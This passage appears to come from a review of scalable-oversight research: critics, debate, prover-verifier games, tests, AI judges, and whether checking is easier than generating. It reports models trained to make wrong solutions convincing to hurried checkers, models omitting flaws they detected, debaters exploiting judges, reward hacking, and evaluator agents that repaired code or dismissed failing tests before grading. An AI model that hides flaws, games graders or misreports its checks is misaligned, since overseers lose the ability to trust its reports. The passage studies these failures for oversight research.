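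When the model itself had written the summaries, people found a fault in 54% of cases without help and 78% with critiques. There was no answer key for these naturally occurring flaws, so a person who accepted a mistaken critique also counted as having found a fault. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write summaries with a deliberately hard-to-spot flaw and then check whether others had found it. Unaided readers found 27% of these planted flaws, and readers with critiques found 45%. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gain is probably real, but readers with critiques still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

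The people who had planted the flaws judged 73% of complaints from evaluators without help valid, and 71% of those from evaluators with help. Evaluators with help complained more, so valid complaints rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Across the whole experiment, complaints about minor faults increased the most.

A model can also recognise a flaw but leave it out of its critique. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The first was to keep the answer that the model scored as less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model critique both answers, have a person judge whether the critiques were valid and how serious they were, and keep the answer with the milder criticism. On summaries, the scores led to better choices than the critiques did, and this gap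 was no smaller for larger models. On addition problems and reading questions, the critiques led to better choices.

Saunders and colleagues suggest that, on summaries, the model may have detected the writing style of a less careful person, so the gap doesn't prove that it had identified specific flaws and left them out. Even so, an evaluator shouldn't assume that an output is sound because the critic reports no serious flaws, and asking the critic for a score as well takes little effort.

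Critics have since improved a lot, and by 2024 CriticGPT was finding more planted bugs than human reviewers. But even a strong critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on scalable oversight has mostly checked whether a judge's verdict is right, and much less often whether the judge found the actual error. Its collection of expert-annotated solutions, in fields from surgery to programming, tests both. Part of the collection consists of arguments that correctly judge a program to be faulty but misidentify the fault. A reviewer who trusted such an argument would reject the program but then repair the wrong line, and would still be scored as correct if the experiment checked only verdicts.

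### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that each debater will search for flaws in the other's case so the judge doesn't have to. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations, which revealed 3.5% of the story in the average debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with GPT-4 Turbo. Wen and colleagues later reused the verdicts from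 this second study for training.

More recent experiments gave judges questions on which they might already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked about little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

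The table shows how often judges chose the right one of two answers.

| Experiment | Before or without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 as debater | | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 61% (adviser), 63% (debate) | 60% | 70% |
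| Carro and colleagues, human judges | 51% (adviser), 41% (debate) | 49% | 58% |

The best results come from the stories, where the judges couldn't read the text. People who can read the whole story get about 89% of such questions right, and Khan and colleagues' human judges did almost as well from debate transcripts of at most 900 words. Debate was evidently an efficient way to give judges information they didn't have. A code reviewer, by contrast, has all of the code but not enough time or skill to check it. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton and others found that when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat having the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also describes smaller gains from debate over a single adviser in earlier work on mathematics, coding and logic.

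Consultancy is also a rather harsh comparison, because few people would keep an adviser who is wrong half the time. In Michael and colleagues' study, dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy was 74%, the judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. If they had behaved the same way with an adviser who was right nine times in ten, their accuracy would have been about 85%, as good as with debate. Accepting all of that adviser's answers would have given 90%, but the judges would have missed all of the adviser's errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) starts from a more realistic baseline, *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

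The most promising finding for debate is that when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate with debate but less accurate with a single adviser. If this also holds for people and for other tasks, debate would help most where ordinary ratings are unreliable.

Judges still need to pay attention. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly 25 debates in which the judge chose the wrong answer. In 46% of them, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other. (A debate could have several such errors.)

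The 2026 result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, so the final 58% has a standard error of about 5 points and is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so random changes of mind would have raised its accuracy towards 50%. Its final accuracy was about 9 points higher than the adviser group's, but that difference has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Accuracy on related questions rose from 51% to 58%, which Carro and colleagues interpret as the benefit carrying over, but the rise was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The larger COVID-19 experiment, with 448 sessions of each kind, is better evidence that debate helps people who already have opinions.

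Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Developers who train models through debate would probably use AI judges for most of the training. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 studies of such training. Debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback in one study, while debaters learned to exploit the judge in the other.

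### Training models to write checkable answers

Critics and debaters leave the original output unchanged, but developers can also train a model to write answers that are easier to check, so that evaluators can check more in the same few minutes.

Training a model only for correctness can make its answers harder for people to evaluate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, rewarded an OpenAI model for getting the right answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable. Contractors who had 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from before this training. The reward depended only on an automatic check of the answer, not on readability or raters' preferences, so those preferences can't explain the decline.

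Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a *prover-verifier game* between a large model and a small one:

1. The small model, the verifier, learns to score solutions so that correct ones score higher than wrong ones. The known answers serve as gold labels.
2. The large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
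3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the game repeats.

In the most successful version, the reward depends on $V'$, the verifier's score minus the average score for that problem and role. If $V'$ is positive, the prover earns $V'$ when the solution's correctness fits the role and $-V'$ when it doesn't. Otherwise, the prover earns $-1$, so correctness affects the reward only for solutions that are more convincing than average.

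The game aims for two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. *Soundness* means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write, even one trained to get wrong solutions accepted. Real models only approximate this.

Over successive rounds, the contractors became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and correct much more often. But they were correct less often than solutions from a model trained for correctness alone, a drop known as the *legibility tax*. Training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to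 fool.

The same training also made the sneaky solutions harder for people to catch, although that result comes from a pilot study with acknowledged design flaws. The method therefore produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes from hurried people. That model is useful for training critics but shouldn't be released to users. The method also needs problems with known answers, and it was tested on school arithmetic, which is much simpler than a 2,000-line code change.

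*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes to avoid the tax by training a solver only to be correct and having a separate translator rewrite its solution in a form that a weaker verifier can check. In the paper's experiments, training was stable and there was no legibility tax. But the evaluator reads the translation instead of the original solution, so a translator that repaired or dropped a faulty step would hide the flaw from the evaluator. The paper proves that the translation is both faithful and checkable in the game's ideal outcome, but training may not reach that outcome.

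### Tests and specifications

Tests let a reviewer check particular cases without having to follow the code, but they miss any case that nobody included.

In a study from March 2026, four people who maintain open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (small changes that each try to fix a reported problem) without knowing whether an AI system or a person had written them. The problems came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a patch as successful if it passes a set of tests. 265 of the patches had passed, but the maintainers would have rejected between half and two thirds of those.

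Some of these patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a flaw. The maintainers rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to measure. So the rejection rate doesn't measure how often broken code passes the tests. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study dates from autumn 2025.

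Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches for 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found an acceptable patch for only one problem.

The maintainers in the study accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the same projects had already accepted, with a standard error of about 7 points. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, but others may reflect flaws that the original reviewers missed or standards that have changed since. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. Still, they rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way to being ready.

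To allow for this strictness, the study divided the AI patches' acceptance rate by 68%. This gives the often-quoted result that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass. The adjustment makes sense if maintainers err only by rejecting good patches. Suppose they accept 34% of the patches that pass. If they accept 68% of the good ones and none of the bad ones, half of the patches are good. But if they also accept 20% of the bad ones, then $0.68g + 0.20(1-g) = 0.34$, and the good share $g$ is only 29%. The human patches were a test of how often maintainers reject work that someone once accepted, but nobody measured how often maintainers accept bad patches.

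Tests can also be wrong. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, found tests in its training data that checked something unrelated to the stated task, and tests that required a typo in the output. A program that followed the instructions would fail these tests.

An *executable specification* is meant to prevent this by stating, before anyone writes the code, what should happen in a given case. For the Billing task in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, one line would be enough: given an approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50, the total is 0. The agent's program would have failed this check immediately. The specification gives evaluators a source of right answers that doesn't depend on the code. But writing one takes knowledge and effort, and the participants who never thought to test a refund probably wouldn't have thought to specify one either.

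### AI judges

When people don't have time to check everything, an AI judge can check it first or in their place. The results vary widely with the judge and the task.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from the reviews. GPT-5.2's criticisms scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for those of each paper's top-rated human reviewer. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised.

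The result is impressive, but the comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. They were told to make at most five criticisms, while the human reviews contained 8.8 on average, and a reviewer who lists only the main points will usually score better per point. Even so, the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. They misjudged the conventions of specialist fields, lost track of material spread over long papers and supplements, and exaggerated minor issues. The study also can't show what share of flaws the reviewers missed, because no one knows all the flaws in the papers.

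AI judges that only read code can be much worse. Fetanat (2026, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*) reran an evaluation of small code-writing models and found that one of them now wrote invalid Python in 67% of its answers, for unknown reasons. Nearly all of these had a mismatched bracket, so Python could not have run them. The AI judge, which also saw a reference solution, approved 61% of the invalid answers and 83% of the valid ones. A syntax check that takes a fraction of a second would have caught every invalid answer.

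The 61% is weak evidence about current judges because it comes from a single incident, and the judge was Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 model. In Fetanat's most striking comparison, the model had 128 attempts per problem. The judge approved at least one answer for 96% of problems, but only 28% had an answer that passed the tests. Much of that gap may come from the tests, because those for one of the two problem sets required a function name that the model wasn't given. When Fetanat supplied the names to the original, undamaged model, its success on that set rose from 12% to 79%.

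Tools help a judge only if it uses them. The Qwen Team built evaluator agents that could run code and had them grade whole software projects, then compared the grades with each project's original tests. The agents often read the code without running it. When they did write tests, they checked functions one at a time, so a project could get a high grade even if it failed when loaded. Some agents repaired the code before grading it, and others dismissed failing tests because they considered the program's different behaviour acceptable.

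Better instructions partly fixed this. The agent picked the best of up to four versions of a project 67% of the time, up from 58%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 60%. With the best instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70%. The projects it graded as good overall averaged only 0.62 out of 1 on the original tests. Those tests are imperfect because a project can meet its description in ways they don't allow for, but a user who relied on the grade would often receive software with serious faults.

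### Shared blind spots and invented faults

A second AI reviewer seems like a cheap way to catch what the first one missed. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same things. If each misses a share $m$ of flaws and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If each reviewer misses $m = 30\%$ of flaws, two independent reviewers together miss 9%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 19.5%, and with a correlation of 1 the second reviewer adds nothing. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers, even though the three AI models came from different companies. This doesn't directly measure overlap in what the reviewers missed, but it suggests that a panel of AI reviewers finds fewer distinct problems than its size implies.

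Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, ran a very small direct test of whether AI reviewers miss the same bugs. He planted five bugs, each breaking a professional rule that a reader can't easily infer from the code, and had four AI reviewers examine each one five times. One program broke a rule about which medical codes may serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it every time. Another swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this in all five attempts, while Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule and called the program correct every time.

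Executable specifications caught all five bugs, but that was close to guaranteed, because Zietsman wrote them to target the bugs he had planted. Two of the four reviewers also came from the same model family. The useful finding is that a reviewer needs to know the rules a program should follow. More reviewers, or more time for the same reviewer, would not have supplied the diagnosis rule. In an earlier round, the descriptions inside the programs had stated the rules, so the reviewer only had to compare the code with the description, and Zietsman had to remove them to test what the reviewer knew. A developer whose project depends on an unusual rule can write it down for the reviewer.

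Sometimes the AI reviewer missed the real fault and criticized something else. One of Zietsman's earlier programs used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two known points. In all five attempts, Claude criticized an assumption in how the data were sorted but approved the method. A human reviewer who saw that criticism would spend time on the sorting and might become more confident in the rest of the program.

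When a critic reports faults that don't exist, checking them takes up time it was supposed to save, but an imperfect critic can still be useful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and a critic flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 135 changes, of which 40 are faulty, so about 70% of the flags are false alarms. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes have about seven times as long for each. In the earlier example, the chance of catching a flaw rose from 12% to 60% when reviewers had time to read everything carefully instead of only a fifth. With this critic, the overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, four times the 12%.

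This assumes that reviewers stay alert through the false alarms, but many of the developers in *Coding With "Enemy"* accepted harmful code despite a monitor's warning. Ten faulty changes also remain among the 865 that nobody reads. If the critic resembles the model that wrote the code, these may be mistakes that both tend to make. Reviewers could check a random sample of unflagged changes to find out, but a sample of 100 would contain only about one of the ten, and reviewers would have a 40% chance of missing that one.

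## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

Researchers who use critics or debate to help evaluators usually assume that judging work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, writes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields, including alignment research (the work of making AI systems behave as people intend). If he is right, people could hand over to AI systems the research that they can't do themselves, or can't do fast enough, and stay in charge by judging the results. His talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the idea as the common theme of scalable oversight.

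Leike accepts that there are exceptions. Two come up in the discussion in another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. A listener pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can make it. Leike cares about whether the claim holds for the work people want from AI systems, and he thinks it holds for academic research.

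### What a quick check promises

Finding the two prime factors of 62,615,533 by trying one prime after another takes 999 divisions, but checking the proposed answer, 7,907 × 7,919, takes one multiplication. According to *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), if the two primes have 1,000 digits each, finding them is practically impossible, while checking them takes a split second.

A check like this makes even a very unreliable source of answers useful. Suppose a share $g$ of a model's answers are right, and an evaluator approves every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones (the false positive rate). The share of approved answers that are right is then

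$$\frac{g}{g + (1-g)f}.$$

Suppose one answer in a thousand is right, and the check approves a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. If $f$ is zero, as it is for multiplication, every approved answer is right, and the user only has to keep checking until one is approved. If $f$ is 1%, about ten wrong answers get through for each right one, so only 9% of the approved answers are right. When right answers are rare, checking therefore has to be extremely reliable as well as easier than producing an answer.

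*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* proves that even in very simple settings, a verifier can make an intractable writing task tractable. But the verifier in that analysis determines whether an unfinished text can still be completed in a way that meets the requirements. In sudoku, that would mean determining whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, which is much harder than checking a full grid.

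People often support the general claim by appealing to *NP*, a class of yes-or-no problems in computer science. A problem belongs to NP if there is a checking procedure $V$ with these properties:

- When the right answer for an input $x$ is "yes", there is some *certificate* $w$, a piece of supporting evidence, for which $V(x,w)$ accepts.
- When the right answer is "no", $V$ rejects every certificate.
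- The length of the certificate and the running time of $V$ grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of $x$.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is evidence that can be checked quickly. For example, "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 10,000?" is in NP because the factor itself is the certificate. If P ≠ NP, as conjectured, some problems in NP cannot be solved comparably quickly.

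NP is defined as the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that are easy to check, so we can't use the definition to decide whether writing a safe program or proposing a good experiment belongs in it. The definition also doesn't guarantee certificates for "no" answers. An input that lets an attacker break in is a short certificate that a program has a security hole. But a reviewer usually wants to be sure that the program has no security hole, which is a claim about every possible input, and no list of harmless inputs can prove it.

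### Objections and replies

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people get the intuition that checking is easier from problems in NP and misapply it to other problems. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints a word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to every nontrivial property of what a program computes.

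These results are compatible with a weaker version of Leike's claim. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a form of Rice's theorem that covers both discovering true statements about programs and checking statements that someone else supplies. They also give a precise sense in which checking is easier, even though it is still impossible in general.

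An obvious reply to Wentworth is that nobody has to judge every possible program. If a developer submits a program that stops only when it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, the reviewer can reject it and ask for something simpler. This is a good reply when the author has no particular tendency to submit borderline work. It is weaker when training has rewarded the author for winning approval, since that also rewards work that fools reviewers. In the online discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a commenter raises this objection to automated alignment research, and another participant answers that it is very unclear how large the problem is for such research. Neither position follows from complexity theory, because both depend on how models behave under training.

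Producers also have the advantage of needing only one approach that works and being able to keep to methods they understand. Reviewers have to deal with whatever they receive, and a flaw can be anywhere in it. *W13 Review*, a set of University of Waterloo course slides, illustrates this with code that runs only when the input's hash, a scrambled version of the input, equals 10. If the hash has $2^{32}$ equally likely values, a million random tests have about a 0.02% chance of running that code. Someone reading the program would see the condition immediately if they got to that line.

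Another warning in the slides is that "You can only verify what you have specified." A company that hires a contractor to write its login system could demand a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification. But somebody would first have to write down everything the company wants, including every kind of break-in it wants to prevent, which could take as much work as writing the system. Often the buyer doesn't know what to ask for. A person who tries an office chair for five minutes may not know which features cause back pain after six months, and so can't check for them.

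Defenders can answer that people manage to buy chairs and hire contractors anyway, and that many valuable properties are easy to check. They can also argue, with good reason, that if people couldn't recognise a sound proposal for making AI safe, even human researchers couldn't convince anyone that their own proposals deserved to be carried out. Relying on researchers' track records wouldn't avoid this problem, because someone had to judge their earlier work.

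This last argument shows that we can't do without evaluation, but it doesn't show that evaluation works. People disagree largely about how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one, and for which tasks. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* points out that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

### When checking is cheap

Checking a factorisation is cheap for reasons that other tasks may or may not share.

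**The specification is complete**, meaning it states everything a right answer needs. "Find two whole numbers whose product is 62,615,533" is nearly complete, but 1 × 62,615,533 also passes. Adding "both greater than 1" rules out that answer.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it when the answer comes with a short certificate of correctness. For example, if the task is to split a large number into two factors, the checker only has to multiply the factors together. Without a certificate, the checker may have to repeat the producer's search.

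Checking is easier when faults are local. Each step of a multiplication is right or wrong regardless of the other steps, so a checker can take them one at a time or split them with other checkers. If a fault can arise between any two parts, the work grows much faster than the number of parts. A program with 200 functions has 19,900 pairs of functions that might not fit together.

| Task | Complete specification? | Short certificate? | Local faults? |
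|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | The filled grid | Yes |
| Sorting function | Yes, for the result | For one output; for all inputs, only with a proof | In one output, yes; in the program, not always |
| Large software change | Rarely | Rarely | Often not |
| Research proposal | No | No | Often not |

To check a completed sudoku, a person confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the puzzle's original digits are unchanged. Changing one digit in a correct grid creates a duplicate in its row, column and box, so a person who checks only the rows will still notice the error. Proving that the puzzle has exactly one solution is a different task, and the completed grid doesn't help with it.

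A sorting function must put its output in order and keep the same items as the input. People easily forget the second requirement, without which a function that always returns an empty list would pass. Checking the order of a million items takes 999,999 comparisons, while sorting them takes roughly 20 million. If the function also reports where each item came from, the checker can quickly confirm that nothing is missing. These checks verify only one output, but a reviewer approving the function has to know that it works on every list, and tests cover only the lists that someone tried. One solution is to run the checks on every output while the program is in use, so that nobody relies on a wrong result even if the function is faulty.

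A large software change seldom comes with a full description of what it should do, or a proof that it does it. Its faults may also involve parts of the code that are far apart, like the earlier mismatch between cents and dollars. Developers can sometimes make such a fault show up in one place. If the program declares cents and dollars as different types of value, a tool can report the mismatch as an error on a single line. This makes the change easier to check for a reviewer of the same ability, but only if someone anticipated the problem.

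A research proposal meets none of the conditions. Researchers weigh importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and there is no evidence yet that the idea works. The worst fault may lie outside the text, for example if another group has already done the experiment.

### The Jacobian counterexample

A mathematical result from July 2026 shows how favourable the conditions for checking an answer can be, even when the problem is famous and hard. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space around each point. The conjecture says that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*).

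Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. It is a map with three inputs and three outputs. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same place. No map can undo that, because it would have to send one point back to three. The third of its three formulas is

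$$2z_1 - 3z_1^2z_2 - z_1^3z_3.$$

At the point $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ this formula gives $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$. At $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ it gives $-2 - \tfrac92 + \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$, and at $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$ every term is zero. Each of the other two formulas also has the same value at all three points. A reader who does this arithmetic and works out the determinant has checked the whole counterexample.

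Finding the map was harder. The determinant could have had as many as 1,329 terms besides the constant, and all of them had to vanish. Tao compares this with the 120 adjustable coefficients in a general polynomial of the same degree as the map's, and concludes that a brute-force search looks highly unlikely to succeed. Even the map's three polynomials together have only 360 coefficients.

This example strongly supports Leike's claim, but the check is easy only because the result is a counterexample, which refutes a general statement with a single case. A proof that the conjecture holds in two dimensions would have to cover infinitely many maps, and nobody could check it by evaluating three points.

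For long arguments, mathematicians can get something similar by writing the proof in a formal language. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) does this for Alpöge's map, using the proof checker Isabelle. The entry is dated the day of his announcement. It also extends the result to every finite dimension from three up, and makes no claim about two. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz used AI to help write the proof, but that is no reason to doubt it, because Isabelle checks the steps regardless of who wrote them.

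A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement. Suppose someone had typed in a table of nine polynomials, called it the Jacobian and proved that its determinant is −2. Isabelle would accept the calculation even if the polynomials weren't the derivatives of the map. Ramos and colleagues ruled this out by also proving that the entries are the right derivatives. Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any conclusion follows from them, so the checker will accept a worthless theorem. For a long proof, reading the statement is far less work than reading the argument, but the reader has to know what the theorem ought to say.

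### Judging research proposals

Research judgement is a harder test of Leike's claim, and the most direct evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each group of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

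At first, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion alone didn't fix this. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required the two scores to differ by at least two points and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs.

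On those pairs, they estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. They calculated the 77% by comparing scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who supplied the label. Agreement was 83% when one such researcher had scored both proposals, but only 50 pairs met that condition.

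Both figures measure agreement with one confident researcher, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. They also apply only to the clearest cases. The 53% better indicates how reliably an expert can judge an ordinary pair of these proposals in the time allowed.

A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the time came to about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for either people or models to form a considered opinion. Some of the disagreements do seem to result from haste. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and 21% from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. Reading more slowly would probably prevent few disagreements of these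 two kinds.

The models' errors were partly systematic. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have matched only about 4 of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. On those same-question pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them not to. They did better when the researchers removed the question. This suggests the models were often applying a different standard, which is easy to do when no complete specification exists.

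Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 did better when it reasoned for longer, matching 48% of the labels at its low effort setting and 60% at its maximum.

Opus 4.6 wrote every proposal in *TASTE*, including those that researchers scored highly, so these scores don't mean that models lack all research ability. For this kind of work, a model may be able to produce a good proposal without being able to tell it from weaker ones. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, though, because Opus 4.6 had already helped filter the proposals, which may have removed the weaknesses that a model notices most easily.

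The qualities of an answer that are easiest to see may also be poor predictors of its other qualities. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In a blind expert review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

Even those experts were predicting whether proposals would succeed. The surest way to check a proposal is to carry it out, and then checking takes as much work as doing the research. The human-written proposals that served as models for *TASTE* each allowed for one or two researchers, four months and up to \$15,000 a month in computing. At that rate, carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would take 200 to 400 researcher-months and up to \$3 million in computing.

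## Do evaluator limits or model ability decide what goes undetected?

Someone with \$3 million and enough researchers could find out which of the *TASTE* proposals work, while an expert with ten minutes for each mostly has to guess. Whether a flaw goes undetected therefore depends on the checking budget as well as on the model. The *detection threshold* combines the two. It is the lowest model ability at which evaluators with a given checking budget miss more than a stated share of flaws. If $m(a,B)$ is the share that evaluators with budget $B$ miss in the work of a model with ability $a$, the threshold for a tolerated share $s$ is

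$$T(B,s) = \min\{a : m(a,B) > s\}.$$

Giving evaluators more time, expertise, information or tools should raise the level of model ability above which they miss flaws. Nobody seems to have measured this threshold for people. Doing so would require testing the same pool of evaluators on several models, with several levels of these resources.

The definition also has a weakness, because its threshold is meaningful only for models with similar training. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, students given ten minutes missed about 30% of wrong programs before the model was trained and 48% afterward, although the model had hardly improved at writing correct programs. If the tolerated share is 40%, the two versions of the model fall on opposite sides of the threshold despite having nearly the same ability.

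### Two views of lasting failure

On one view, a flaw goes undetected whenever it is beyond what the evaluator can check in practice, so even a model much weaker than its evaluators can get wrong work approved. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, come close to this view in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that alignment research done by AI agents could pass extensive human checks and still be badly wrong, even if no agent is *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

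Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Agents also make mistakes that a human colleague probably wouldn't. In one of their examples, an agent names a file `scheming_test.py`, which could reveal to the model under test what the test is for. Any reviewer could understand that problem, but few would think to look for it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the volume of AI-written research to make reviewers hurry. Only one of their reasons, that future research may rest on arguments nobody can follow, clearly requires a model more able than people.

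The other view is that evaluators will keep missing flaws only if the model is more able than they are, because more time, experts and aids would eventually expose a weaker model's flaws. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that overseeing systems less smart than humans "should not be that hard". If a person can read the record of what a model did and reliably recognise a problem, developers can keep making changes until the problem is gone. This stops working when the record is too complex for anyone to understand.

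Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who replied to the post, is more optimistic. He argues that if a misaligned model were doing research, people would have plenty of time to examine it with the previous model's help. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike also places the difficulty in the future. He says developers can simply pay people to judge ambiguous tasks for now, but eventually that won't work.

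Both views could be right, because the first concerns the share of flaws that evaluators miss with their current budget, and the second concerns what happens as the budget grows. People really disagree about whether anyone will spend the larger budget in time and on the outputs that need it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes an organisation's *oversight capacity* (its expertise, labour and monitoring tools) from the oversight it achieves, since cost or negligence can leave capacity unused. Hubinger concedes that some records are now so long that reviewers benefit from AI help, but he attributes this to how much the model does, not to its work being too hard for people to assess. Someone who holds the first view would reply that the amount of work is enough to support it.

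### Weak models and hurried people

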